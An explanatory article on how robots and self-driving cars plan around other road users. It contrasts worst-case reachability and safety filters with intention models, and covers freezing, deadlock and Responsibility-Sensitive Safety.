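# Treating other AI agents as bounded disturbances or modelling their intentions

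## The two ways to plan around another agent

A robot, self-driving car or game-playing program that shares its surroundings with other decision-makers needs some assumption about what they will do. Designers have two main ways to provide one. *Worst-case planning* assumes limits on what the other agent might do and looks for a plan that stays safe against every action within them, without estimating which actions are likely. An *intention model* estimates what the other agent wants, or what rule it follows, and predicts its actions from that. Worst-case planning developed in control engineering, and intention models developed in artificial intelligence and game theory. Research on automated driving uses both, because a car has to avoid collisions and still reach its destination.

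A small example shows where the two approaches differ. Two cars, A and B, meet head-on at a stretch of street where parked vehicles leave room for only one. Each chooses Go or Wait. If one goes and the other waits, both get through; the car that goes scores 2, and the car that waits scores 1 because it gets through later. If both wait, each scores 0. If both go, they crash and each scores −10. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

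| | B waits | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | 2, 1 | −10, −10 |
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

*Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is built around nearly the same scene, in which two vehicles share a narrow corridor and either can pull into a waiting lane while the other proceeds. The scene also meets the definition of an interaction that *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) takes from traffic research, in which at least two road users behave as if they might both be about to occupy the same space at the same time. Unlike the narrow street, a crossing with traffic lights has signals that determine who goes first, so two drivers on different arms of it usually don't interact in this sense.

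### What the table recommends

A *best response* is the action that does best against a given prediction of the other agent's action. If A predicts that B will wait, A's best response is Go (2 against 0). If A predicts that B will go, A's best response is Wait (1 against −10). Each car therefore wants to do the opposite of what the other does. Game theorists call this an anti-coordination game, and the best-known example is chicken. In textbook chicken, a driver who swerves does better if the other swerves too, but here a car that waits does better if the other goes.

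The *maximin action* is the one whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Choosing it doesn't require predicting what the other agent will do. The worst outcome of Go is −10 and the worst outcome of Wait is 0, so the maximin action is Wait.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. When A goes and B waits, A would drop from 2 to 0 by waiting and B would drop from 1 to −10 by going, so neither switches. The same holds with the roles reversed. When both wait, either car could gain 2 by going, and when both go, either could gain 11 by waiting, so neither of those cells is an equilibrium. That leaves two equilibria in the table, each with one car going and the other waiting, and the payoffs don't favour either one.

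There is a third equilibrium if the cars may randomise. Suppose B goes with probability $p$. Then A's average payoff is $2(1-p) - 10p = 2 - 12p$ from Go and $p$ from Wait. These are equal at $p = 2/13$, about 15 percent, and if both cars go with that probability, neither can gain by changing its own strategy. Each car then expects only 2/13 of a point, whereas even the waiting car gets 1 point in the other two equilibria.

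### From the table to a moving car

The table treats the whole encounter as one simultaneous choice. On a real street it takes several seconds, and describing it requires a few more terms. The *state* is everything about the scene that affects what can happen next, which here means the position and speed of each car. An *action* is what an agent does at a given moment, such as braking. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, such as "enter the narrow stretch if it is empty and the oncoming car is more than 40 metres from it; otherwise stop short". Qi and colleagues allow a strategy to depend on the entire history of the encounter, and call it memoryless if it depends only on the current state. A memoryless policy cannot take into account that the other car has already hesitated twice.

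Control engineers write the motion of the scene as

$$x' = f(x, u, d),$$

where $x$ is the state, $x'$ its rate of change, $u$ one's own action and $d$ the other agent's. If the cars drive in a straight line, $x$ has four components: A's position and speed, and B's position and speed. Each position changes at the rate of the corresponding speed. A's speed changes at the rate $u$, its acceleration, and B's at the rate $d$. All of that is physics, and A's designers know it well. What they don't know is $d$, and the two approaches are two answers to the question of what $d$ may be.

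In worst-case planning, A assumes that B's action $d$ could be any element of a set $D$, called the *disturbance set*. If no ordinary car brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared or accelerates faster than 3, then $D$ is the interval from −8 to 3, and A prepares for every acceleration in it, in any order. The name comes from older uses of the same mathematics, in which $d$ is a gust of wind or an error in the engineer's model of the machine. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026), a paper on safe control, sets out the usual rules, which treat the disturbance as an opponent that tries to drive the system into failure states while the controller tries to keep it out. The disturbance can react to everything the controller has done so far but cannot foresee what it will do next. This gives the disturbance a slight advantage and makes the result conservative. Engineers can then use a reachability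 computation to find the states from which the disturbance can force a failure. A controller that starts outside that region and steers away at its edge never enters it, provided that B's actions stay within $D$. The guarantee no longer holds if, for example, B has better tyres than the designers allowed for and can brake harder than they assumed.

In an intention model, $d$ is whatever B's goals lead it to do. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, define a model of another agent as a function that takes part of the observed interaction history and predicts the agent's next action, its goals, or its general class of behaviour. The prediction can depend on $u$. For example, B will probably carry on if A stops, and will probably brake if A is already in the narrow stretch. A can get through because B is likely to brake, and no disturbance set can express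 that likelihood.

### A scale between the two

The two approaches are closer than they look, because a prediction is in effect a small disturbance set containing one or a few actions. If the prediction is vague enough, the set includes almost every action.

*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that can be adjusted between these two approaches. The robot keeps a probability distribution over the actions a nearby person might take, discards every action whose probability falls below a threshold $\delta$, and treats the remaining ones as equally possible. When $\delta$ is zero, the robot guards against everything the person could physically do. As $\delta$ rises, it guards against fewer actions, keeping those the model rates most probable.

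One test of the thresholded planner used a case where the robot's model was wrong. The model had a person walking to one of two goals, but the person walked straight ahead, between them. A planner that relied on the exact probabilities gave too little weight to the middle path and collided with the person. The thresholded planner kept "straight ahead" in its set of likely actions, even at a fairly high threshold of 0.2, and went around the person safely. Trials with a small wheeled robot and a human participant gave the same result. The method still depends on the probabilities, but they only need to be accurate enough to separate the person's likely actions from the unlikely ones.

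Other designs automatically adjust how much they rely on their model of the other agent. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) make the robot's predictions more uncertain when the person's behaviour stops fitting the model. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) similarly widens the spread of predicted actions as confidence falls.

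On the narrow street, the threshold decides what A does. Suppose A's model gives B a 5 percent chance of going. With a threshold of 10 percent, "B goes" drops out of the set and A goes; with a threshold of 1 percent, it stays in and A waits. A planner that averages over the probabilities would go, since 5 percent is below the break-even figure of 2/13. But that figure depends on the table's mild crash payoff of −10. With a payoff of −1,000, break-even falls to about 0.2 percent, and a planner that is quite confident B will wait behaves much like one with no prediction.

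### Obstacle, follower or fellow reasoner

Intention models differ in how sophisticated they assume the other driver to be. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) starts from the general case, a game in which the robot and human each have their own goals and neither fully knows the other's, and then works through simplifications. Three ways of modelling another driver recur in this literature.

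A can treat B as **a moving obstacle**, predicting a path for B and staying off it. The predicted path doesn't depend on what A does. Dragan says this was the typical approach in automated driving. She criticizes it for making cars so cautious that they get stuck at four-way stops or never manage to merge on a highway. In the street example, B's predicted path runs through the narrow stretch, so A always waits when B is approaching. Worst-case planning has the same weakness for a slightly different reason. It lets $d$ react to $u$, but only in the most harmful way, so A's plan also ignores the room B would make.

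**A follower that responds.** A assumes that B will take A's action as given and choose its own best response. A then picks the action whose response suits A best. In the table, if A goes, B's best response is Wait, which gives A 2. If A waits, B's best response is Go, which gives A 1, so A goes. Dragan's group built a car on this principle, having first learned the human driver's reward function from data. The car merged in front of people because it expected them to slow down. At an intersection where it did better by letting the person go first, it backed up, which made it safer for the person to go and worked as a signal. In a driving simulator with real people, the car scored significantly better than when it treated them as obstacles. The score was the car's own reward, so the result is better evidence of efficiency than of how people liked the car's driving.

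*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019) uses common traffic rules to assign a leader and a follower to each pair of cars. Without such a rule, this approach has a flaw, because the other agent may be running the same calculation with the roles reversed.

**B may also reason about A**, with beliefs that include what A expects of B. Researchers call this *theory of mind*. It matters because A's movements then also communicate information to B. Wang and colleagues describe each driver as both a sender and a receiver of information, and warn that a car that wavers between yielding and passing confuses everybody around it. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) describes the resulting difficulty for planning. The car's plan depends on its predictions of other drivers, and those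 predictions depend on its plan, so it cannot finish one before starting the other.

Solving the full game is the most faithful of the three treatments and the hardest to use. Dragan gives three reasons for not doing it. The computation is intractable. When the players' goals differ, the game has many equilibria, and the robot can't tell which one the person has in mind. People also don't make everyday decisions by solving games. The second problem can arise even in a two-by-two game.

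### Safety, progress and two ways of getting stuck

*Safety* means that nothing bad ever happens, such as a crash. *Progress* means that something good eventually happens, such as the car getting through. A car needs both, because it could stay safe by never leaving its garage, and if it always went, it could crash into another car that did the same.

A concept from Qi and colleagues shows how safety and progress differ. They call an action *robust* if it leads to an acceptable joint outcome whichever of its reasonable actions the other agent picks. If "acceptable" means only that nobody crashes, Wait is robust. If it means that exactly one car goes, A has no robust action, because Go fails if B goes and Wait fails if B waits. On this street A can secure safety on its own, though a car already moving fast may not be able to, but progress also depends on what B does.

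*Freezing* occurs when an agent stops because it judges every available path unsafe. Even if B is an empty parked car, A will stay put if its disturbance set includes B pulling out at any moment and every route past B crosses somewhere B might go. A's assumptions cause the freeze, so more courteous behaviour from B wouldn't help.

*Deadlock* occurs when two or more agents each wait for another, so that none moves, although any of them could leave if another gave way. Two frozen cars facing each other are in deadlock. Cars can also deadlock without freezing, as when two cars with good intention models each predict that the other will go, and so wait.

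Robotaxis have got stuck this way on real streets. Jalopnik's *Waymo Three Way Is Not As Thrilling At It Sounds* describes three Waymos that blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco until an employee arrived. In October 2026, Herger posted video of a standoff between cars from Waymo, Amazon's Zoox and Tesla in *First Robotaxi Triell* (2026). 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), an item on a Chinese news portal, places it on a narrow street in Austin with cars parked along both sides. By its account, the Waymo kept inching forward while the Tesla tried reversing to make room, and after several rounds of this they were still stuck. This is a second-hand description of a video, and nobody outside the companies knows what the software was computing. If it is right, at least one of the cars was trying to yield, so the standoff can't be explained entirely by all of them being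 too timid.

### Where the two traditions come from

Intention modelling is about as old as game theory. Albrecht and Stone trace it to "fictitious play", which George Brown described in 1951. In it, each player assumes that the other will keep choosing actions with the frequencies seen so far, and responds to that. From the late 1970s, researchers in artificial intelligence worked on plan recognition, the task of inferring someone's goals from their actions, and applied it to dialogue systems that had to work out what a user wanted. The term *opponent modelling* comes from competitive games such as chess, where the dominant method was minimax, which optimises each move against an opponent who never errs. By the 1980s and 1990s, researchers were building programs that got better results than minimax by exploiting opponents' known limitations.

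The worst-case tradition comes from differential games, in which players steer a moving system in continuous time. Rufus Isaacs worked out much of the theory in the 1950s, on problems of pursuit and evasion, and the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation is central to modern reachability analysis. Researchers in robust control adopted the framework and treated the disturbance as the opponent. *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2024) gives the standard formulation, a two-player zero-sum game between control and disturbance.

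"Zero-sum" means that whatever one player gains the other loses. Worst-case planning therefore does use an opponent model, a fixed one in which the other agent wants exactly what would hurt the planner most. That model is accurate for chess but not for the narrow street, where B also loses 10 in a crash. Qi and colleagues argue that adversarial behaviour is rare in traffic generally. They point to results showing that some tasks that are impossible against a hostile environment become possible if the other agents can be assumed to pursue goals of their own. A designer who doesn't make that assumption gives up those tasks but gets a guarantee that doesn't depend on judging B's intentions correctly.

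## Planning for the worst case, and why it can stop a robot from moving

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which finds the states from which a disturbance can force a failure, is the most thoroughly developed form of worst-case planning. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005) gave the method its modern form in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*. The narrow street is a good first example because it can be solved by hand.

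### Solving the narrow street

Cars A and B approach each other head-on. The state consists of the gap $r$ between the front bumpers and the two speeds, $v_A$ and $v_B$. A can choose any acceleration $u$ from −8 to 3 metres per second squared, and the disturbance set $D$ gives B the same range. Failure means the cars touch while A is still moving.

The most harmful thing B can do is accelerate at 3 the whole time, and A's best reply is to brake at 8. A then stops after $v_A/8$ seconds, having covered $v_A^2/16$ metres. In that time B covers $v_Av_B/8 + 3v_A^2/128$ metres. What remains of the gap when A comes to rest is

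$$V = r - \frac{v_A^2}{16} - \frac{v_A v_B}{8} - \frac{3v_A^2}{128}.$$

If both cars are travelling at 10 metres per second, this comes to $r - 21.1$, so A has to start braking while B is still more than 21.1 metres away. If A could count on B to brake equally hard, 12.5 metres would be enough. The worst-case assumption therefore adds 8.6 metres to the distance A needs.

The *value function* $V$ gives each state the result when A does its best to keep the gap open and B does its best to close it. Where $V$ is positive, A can stop in time whatever B does. The states where $V$ is zero or negative, from which B can force a crash, make up the *avoid set*.

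### The equation

Few scenes have a formula as neat as this, and the general method gets $V$ from an equation. It starts by replacing a yes-or-no question (do the cars crash?) with a question about an amount (how close do they come?). Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, a tutorial on the method, describe this as turning a "game of kind" into a "game of degree". In symbols,

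$$V(x,t)=\min_{\gamma}\ \max_{u}\ \min_{s\in[t,0]}\ \ell(x(s)).$$

Here $\ell(x)$ measures how far state $x$ is from a collision, and it is zero or negative when the agents touch. The encounter runs from a negative time $t$ to time 0, and the innermost minimum is the value of $\ell$ at the closest approach. A chooses its actions $u$ to make this value as large as possible, while the disturbance's strategy $\gamma$ makes it as small as possible, again without foreseeing A's actions.

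Mitchell and colleagues proved that this $V$ solves

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\min\{0,\,H\}=0,\qquad H=\max_{u}\,\min_{d\in D}\ \nabla V\cdot f(x,u,d),\qquad V(x,0)=\ell(x).$$

The product $\nabla V\cdot f$ is the rate at which $V$ changes as the scene moves, and $H$ is that rate when A takes its best action and the disturbance is the worst one for that action. A computer starts at time 0, where $V$ is the distance $\ell$, and works backwards in small steps, lowering $V$ wherever $H$ is negative. Taking the minimum with 0 stops $V$ from rising again, since cars that touch and then separate have still crashed.

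The street formula satisfies this. A's action enters $\nabla V\cdot f$ only through the term $-u\,(v_A/8+v_B/8+3v_A/64)$, which is largest at full braking. B's action enters only through $-d\,v_A/8$, which is smallest at full acceleration. With $u=-8$ and $d=3$, all the terms cancel and $H=0$. So when B accelerates fully, A's margin stays constant if A brakes fully and shrinks otherwise.

The theorem had a gap that took two decades to close properly. In *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Hirsch, McEneaney, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) showed that, for each state and each choice of $u$, the set of motions the disturbance can produce must also be convex. This means that the set contains everything between any two of its members. In their counterexample, the disturbance can push hard left or hard right but never gently, and the equation puts some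 states in the avoid set from which the controller can escape. The narrow street meets the condition because B can choose any acceleration in an interval. Hirsch and colleagues don't think practitioners need to worry about the gap.

A bigger practical problem is the amount of computation. The computer has to store $V$ at every point of a grid, and each additional number in the state multiplies the size of the grid. In 2005 Mitchell and colleagues could work interactively with up to three dimensions, while four or five were slow but feasible. A model of two cars with realistic steering needs at least seven. Leung, Schmerling and colleagues took 70 hours on an eight-core processor to solve one on about ten million grid points, a coarse grid by the field's standards (*On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, 2020). They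 stored the results in a table to look up while driving, but this fixes $D$ in advance. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a real-time solver for graphics processors, which would let a robot recompute $V$ as it drives.

### A safety filter on a full-size car

Once a designer has $V$, they can use it in a *safety filter*, a component that overrides a planner's action when that action could lead to an unavoidable collision. The filter works with any planner, including one that relies on an intention model. On the street, the filter lets A's planner control the car while $V$ is well above zero, and makes the car brake when $V$ gets close to zero.

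Leung and colleagues built such a filter into X1, an experimental full-size car at Stanford. The planner used a probabilistic model of the human driver and produced a new path about three times a second. A tracking controller adjusted steering and braking 100 times a second to follow that path. When $V$ fell to a small buffer of 0.05, the filter limited the controller to commands that would keep $V$ from falling further, even against the other car's worst response. The controller still picked whichever of those commands was closest to the plan.

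The task was "traffic weaving", in which two cars start side by side and must swap lanes within a short distance, as cars do when joining and leaving a motorway. X1 drove at about 8 metres per second. For safety, the other car was either a virtual one that a person steered with a joystick or a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled car. The drivers sometimes swerved carelessly into X1's path. Leung and colleagues compared their filter with the older design, in which the avoidance manoeuvre takes over completely once $V$ gets low. The older filter made X1 swerve far outside its lanes. The new filter scored almost as well on safety, and the ride was nearly as smooth as with no filter. In simulation, a controller that assumed the human car would hold its current speed and heading crashed when the human car curved towards it.

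In theory, $V$ should never drop below zero while the filter is running, but it did in every case examined, including the simulations. In one run it fell from about 0.5 to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second, which means that a determined opponent could then have forced an overlap of 30 centimetres. The main cause was probably the model of the robot's own car, which let the steering jump to any angle at once, while X1's steering needs about two seconds to go from one extreme to the other. A larger buffer would have allowed for that, but it would have had to exceed 0.5, roughly the value of $V$ when the two cars are just driving side by side. The filter would then have prevented the lane swap even with a considerate driver in the other car.

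### What the guarantee covers

If A starts in a state where $V$ is positive, and acts on the filter's instructions, it will not have the kind of collision that $\ell$ describes within the period the computation covers. That is a strong statement, and it depends on all of the following:

- B's actions stay inside $D$ at every moment. It makes no difference why B does what it does.
- The equations of motion $f$ match the real cars. X1's steering shows what happens otherwise.
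- A measures the state accurately and quickly enough. If a van hides B, then B isn't in the state at all.
- The stored table is accurate. Mitchell and colleagues warn that their numerical scheme aims for the closest approximation, so its errors can fall on the unsafe side as well as the safe one.
- The model includes everyone who matters.

The period can be unlimited only if B cannot outrun A. Leung and colleagues gave both cars the same limits on power, steering and friction partly for this reason.

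The last condition in the list is harder to meet than it looks, because guaranteeing safety for each pair of agents doesn't guarantee it for a group of three. Suppose cars A, B and C are all driving at 10 metres per second, with B one metre ahead of A and C one metre behind. If B brakes at 8 metres per second squared, A can stay safe by braking equally hard. If C accelerates at 3, A can stay safe by accelerating at the same rate. But if B brakes while C accelerates, A can't avoid both. A filter that checks one pair at a time detects no problem until the two checks require contradictory actions. Solving for all three cars together would reveal the danger, but the larger state takes much more computation. Leung and colleagues had a similar problem with one other car and a wall. They handled the two separately because a joint computation was too demanding. When they used a second reachability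 filter for the wall, the simulated car braked almost to a standstill and then steered as hard as it could. They concede that an absolute guarantee may often be impossible with several other road users.

The guarantee also does not ensure progress. Two cars stopped nose to nose, half a metre apart, in the narrow stretch have $V=0.5$, so the filter classifies this state as safe. The same mathematics can compute the states from which A is certain to get through, but on this street there are hardly any, because a worst-case B can always drive into the narrow stretch and park.

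### Two cheaper relatives

*Robust model predictive control* plans a few seconds ahead from the current state, so it doesn't have to compute $V$ for every state. It requires the plan to keep the robot within its limits for every sequence of disturbances in $D$, carries out the first step, and then plans again. The guarantee normally covers only the planned seconds, unless the designer also requires each plan to end in a state known to be safe.

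A *control barrier function* is a function $h$ that is positive in safe states. The controller must obey $\dot h \ge -\alpha h$ for some positive constant $\alpha$, so the closer $h$ gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and it never becomes negative. Checking this constraint takes little computation, but finding a suitable $h$ is hard. Vats, Xia and Figueroa (2026), in *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies*, describe how a robot can stall when $h$ is simply its distance to an obstacle. If the robot approaches the obstacle exactly head-on, the safety correction can cancel its motion towards its goal, even though there is a way round. The stall disappeared when they computed $h$ from the robot's whole future path, as reachability does. No other agent was involved, so the geometry of the safety constraint can be enough to stall a robot.

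### A pedestrian at the kerb

A car travelling at 10 metres per second that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 6.25 metres and 1.25 seconds to stop. A pedestrian who stands one metre from the lane and can move at 2 metres per second could be in it after half a second. When the pedestrian is 6 metres ahead, the car is already in the avoid set. If the pedestrian steps out now, the car will hit them even if it brakes immediately, though at only 2 metres per second.

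So the car should have slowed down earlier. To pass safely, it must be able to stop within the half second that the pedestrian needs to reach the lane, which means driving at no more than 4 metres per second, or about 14 kilometres per hour. With a delay of a quarter of a second for sensing and braking, the limit drops to 2 metres per second, a fast walk. These limits don't depend on what the pedestrian intends, so someone waiting for a bus with their back to the road slows the car as much as someone about to run across.

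This calculation at least accounts for the car's ability to see the pedestrian move and react. Many planners use a cruder method: they compute the pedestrian's *reachable set*, all the positions the pedestrian could be in after a given time, and look for a path that stays out of it. Leung and colleagues criticise this because the plan ignores what the robot will observe on the way, so the region the robot must avoid keeps growing.

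In a corridor 6 metres wide, one person in the middle who can walk at 2 metres per second in any direction could touch either wall after 1.5 seconds. A robot 0.6 metres wide is no longer guaranteed a gap after 1.2 seconds. With two people, each 1.5 metres from a wall, the last guaranteed gap closes after 0.6 seconds. A robot that plans three seconds ahead for the worst case will therefore find no way through, even though the corridor is almost empty. Engineers reduce the problem by keeping the planning horizon short and recomputing often, but the robot may then steer into a spot it would have avoided by looking further ahead.

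Worst-case reasoning isn't always this cautious. Mitchell and colleagues applied a worst-case method to about 1,600 cases from the air traffic control centre that covers northern California and Nevada, treating each aircraft in a pair as a pursuer of the other. The method caught every potential conflict and raised only three false alarms. Aircraft at cruising altitude must keep five nautical miles apart and cannot turn quickly on that scale, so in the time that matters an aircraft can reach only a small part of the space around it. A pedestrian at arm's length from a robot, by contrast, can reach most of the nearby space in the time that matters.

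### The freezing robot problem

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, described how a mobile robot in a crowd freezes or makes pointless evasive manoeuvres once its surroundings pass a certain level of complexity. They called this the freezing robot problem. *Frozone* (2020), which describes a later navigation method, adds that a frozen robot may also oscillate indefinitely, and that this can end in a collision.

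These planners predicted people's movements with probabilities instead of assuming the worst case, but the effect is much the same. The further ahead a planner predicts, the less certain each person's position becomes, and the area it has to avoid grows like the discs in the corridor. Trautman and Patel, in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, call this an uncertainty explosion.

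Most earlier work tried to keep the robot moving by predicting each person better, either with more informative models or by capping the uncertainty. Trautman and Krause argued that this misses the cause. If a group of people walks towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, there is no gap for it to use, even with perfect knowledge of where each of them would walk if it weren't there. When people walk through a crowd, the others shift slightly and make room, which Trautman and Krause called joint collision avoidance. A planner that predicts everyone separately cannot find a gap that will open only because the robot is coming. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats the argument and concludes that a robot in a dense crowd needs a model of how it and the people avoid each other jointly.

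Their own model therefore treats the robot as one more member of the crowd. It has the form

$$p(\text{all paths}) \;\propto\; \psi(\text{all paths})\ \prod_i p_i(\text{path}_i),$$

where the paths include the robot's. Each $p_i$ is a prediction for one agent alone, a probability distribution over whole curves fitted to how that agent has moved so far and where it seems to be heading. The factor $\psi$ ties them together. It is close to zero for any combination in which two agents come too near each other at the same moment, and close to one otherwise. The planner looks for the most probable combination, the robot follows its own path in it, and the planner recomputes as people move.

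A made-up example shows how much $\psi$ matters. Two people stand between the robot and its goal, and the gap is wide enough only if both step aside. Predicted separately, each steps aside 30 percent of the time, so the gap opens 9 percent of the time whatever the robot does, and a cautious planner stops. If $\psi$ is 0.01 when the robot walks into someone and 1 when it doesn't, the probability that both people step aside, given that the robot goes forward, becomes $0.09/(0.09+0.91\times0.01)$, or about 91 percent. The increase comes entirely from assuming that people don't let robots walk into them. That is usually true, but the result would be the same for two people who hadn't noticed the robot.

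Trautman and Krause tested the model on a recording of pedestrians entering and leaving a building. The planner did about as well as the real pedestrians or better, while a planner that only capped its uncertainty was highly overcautious. This is limited evidence because the recorded pedestrians could not react to the planner.

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2013), Trautman, Ma and colleagues ran a better test, sending a real robot through dense crowds 488 times. At densities near one person per square metre, an extended version of the joint model did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A state-of-the-art planner without a cooperation model behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A simple reactive planner, of a kind common in robot tour guides, failed above 0.55 people per square metre. The safety result is surprising because planning without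 expecting cooperation should have made the robot more careful, but evasive moves in a crowd can also be dangerous. Trautman argues in his thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, that the two losing planners share the main features of nearly every existing method. That would make the result quite general, though other groups may not accept that their planners resemble either.

Turnwald et al. agree that planners which predict each person's movement separately lead to detours, stop-and-go motion, standstill and, at worst, collisions. One proposed remedy is to model how people cooperate, but Lo, Fernandez and colleagues object in *Towards Safe Motion Planning in Human Workspaces* that such models are based on crowds of people, who behave differently around a robot. *Frozone* instead tracks the pedestrians near the robot, marks the area where they are likely to make it freeze, and steers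 around that area in advance. This doesn't require the pedestrians to cooperate, but it does need room for a detour, which a corridor or narrow street may not have.

### How many safe actions a filter refuses

Designers have long called safety filters conservative without saying by how much. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) quantifies this for filters that learn from camera images instead of solving an equation. In the test, a simulated ball had to reach a goal in a U-shaped maze with one randomly placed block. Each filter scored the planner's proposed action and made the ball brake if the score exceeded a threshold. The researchers set each threshold so that the filter would let through about 2 percent of unsafe actions.

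At that setting, the three filters refused 30, 32 and 16 percent of the safe actions in logged data. They differed in what their image-processing network had learned. One filter used the planner's own network, one used a version of it with safety labels added to its training, and one had a separate network that learned only from safety labels. The planner then drove with each:

| Filter | Ended without goal or contact | Reached goal | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
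|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| Planner's own network | 61% | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| Planner's network with safety labels | 68% | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety network | 22% | 72% | 6% | 1% |

The goal and no-progress figures cover only the runs in which the ball could reach the goal, and the contact figures cover all runs. With the two more conservative filters, the ball got stuck in most runs although nothing else in the maze moved. The filter on the planner's own network also could not tell whether the block was in the way, because that network had discarded the block. It met its 2 percent target overall but let through 15 percent of the hazards that the block caused. It made up the difference by refusing a great many harmless moves near the walls and elsewhere, so a robot that stops often is not necessarily avoiding the right hazards.

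This result comes from a single simulated maze, and the 2 percent figure holds only for actions like the random ones in the calibration data. Mootz and colleagues leave extending it to a planner's own actions for future work. But the trade-off is likely to carry over, because a filter with a blurred view of the scene can keep missed hazards rare only by also rejecting many safe actions.

### Is a stopped robot a safe robot?

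The usual defence of this caution is that stopping needlessly wastes some time, but going at the wrong moment may kill someone. That argument is hard to dispute for a single encounter, but it gets weaker when encounters repeat and people learn from them.

*Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (2022), a review, cites a questionnaire, a video analysis and a theoretical model, all of which suggest that pedestrians may take advantage of cars that always yield once they learn that they do. In the narrow-street table, a car that always waits still scores 1, because it gets through second. But if one oncoming driver after another has learned that it waits, it never gets through. The evidence so far covers what people say they would do, what they do in early encounters and what a model predicts. None of it shows pedestrians across a city holding up cars all day.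 The people in the 488 crowd runs made room for a robot they could easily have blocked, but they had little to gain from blocking it, whereas someone who steps out in front of a car avoids a wait.

The review proposes a game called Sequential Chicken as an answer. A pedestrian and a car approach the same point on a grid, and each moves one or two squares per turn. Both lose a little from delay and a lot from a collision. When both play optimally, the car occasionally refuses to yield, and even less often the two collide. According to the review, that small risk makes some pedestrians give way and lets the car through. On the narrow street with a crash payoff of −1,000, cars that randomise in equilibrium each go about 0.2 percent of the time and crash about once in 250,000 meetings. A regulator seems very unlikely to approve a policy of sometimes hitting people, and the review also considers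 milder penalties than a collision. One might be to edge forward until a pedestrian feels uncomfortable.

The robot in Lo and colleagues (2021) plans with an ordinary prediction of what people will do, and assumes the worst only at the point in a plan where an immediate collision becomes possible. With simulated pedestrians whose behaviour came from a field study, it avoided 55 percent of the unexpected stops that a baseline planner made, with no collisions. They counted a collision only if the robot was within 0.8 metres of a person while moving faster than 0.3 metres per second. When in trouble, the robot slows to that speed instead of halting, because people are good at avoiding slow objects and a full stop looks unnatural in a crowd.

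So even this robot's emergency behaviour relies on people to do their part, and the same is true of a car that stops. On the narrow street, $D$ allows B to keep accelerating after A has stopped and to drive into it. The formula for $V$ ignores that crash only because the definition of failure excludes it. If every contact counted as a failure, A would have no safe state unless it could reverse as fast as B could advance. A designer has to decide either that being hit while stationary is not A's failure, or that B will avoid a stationary car. The second option is a modest intention model, and traffic rules give some grounds for it. It is a very good model on a slow street with a clear view, but a poor one just past a bend or in the fast lane of a motorway, where a car that brakes to a halt relies on the driver behind to notice in time.

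## Assuming that others follow the rules

A planner can also limit the disturbance set to what a reasonable road user might do, and rely on the other agent to help avoid a crash. On the narrow street, A then prepares for B to react late or brake gently, but not for B to accelerate into a car that has already stopped. Most people make assumptions like these when they drive, and even the worst-case filters in the previous section treat a stationary car as safe only under such an assumption.

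The best-known version for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, set out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They wanted rules that engineers could prove things about, because they thought road testing could never settle whether a car was safe enough. Human drivers have roughly one fatal accident per million hours. Demonstrating a rate a thousand times lower would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and the testing would have to start again whenever the planning software changed.

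### Five rules and a proper response

RSS is an interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when they do things that could harm others. It has five rules:

- Don't hit the car in front.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Don't insist on your right of way. A green light doesn't entitle a car to drive into one that is stuck in the junction.
- Be careful where you can't see far.
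- If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

Most of the paper turns these rules into formulas. Two cars are in a *dangerous situation* when they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, given limits on how hard each may brake and accelerate. Each car then has a short response time before it must carry out its *proper response*. A car that has come too close to the one ahead must brake at a minimum rate or harder until the distance is safe again. The car ahead only has to avoid braking harder than an agreed maximum.

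If every car always responds properly, no two cars ever collide. The proof is by induction. Before two cars can touch, the distance between them must become unsafe. The safe distance leaves just enough room for a proper response that starts at that moment, so the cars either get back to a safe distance or stop without touching. The same argument applies each time the distance becomes unsafe again.

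Car A has to respond only to the car in front, so it can work out its response to each neighbour separately, without the contradictory demands that pairwise filters can produce. Each duty to respond caps A's acceleration, and A obeys the lowest cap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the contradictions would return if a front car also had a duty to speed up for a fast car behind it. Without this duty, the car behind may still hit A, although that car would be responsible under RSS.

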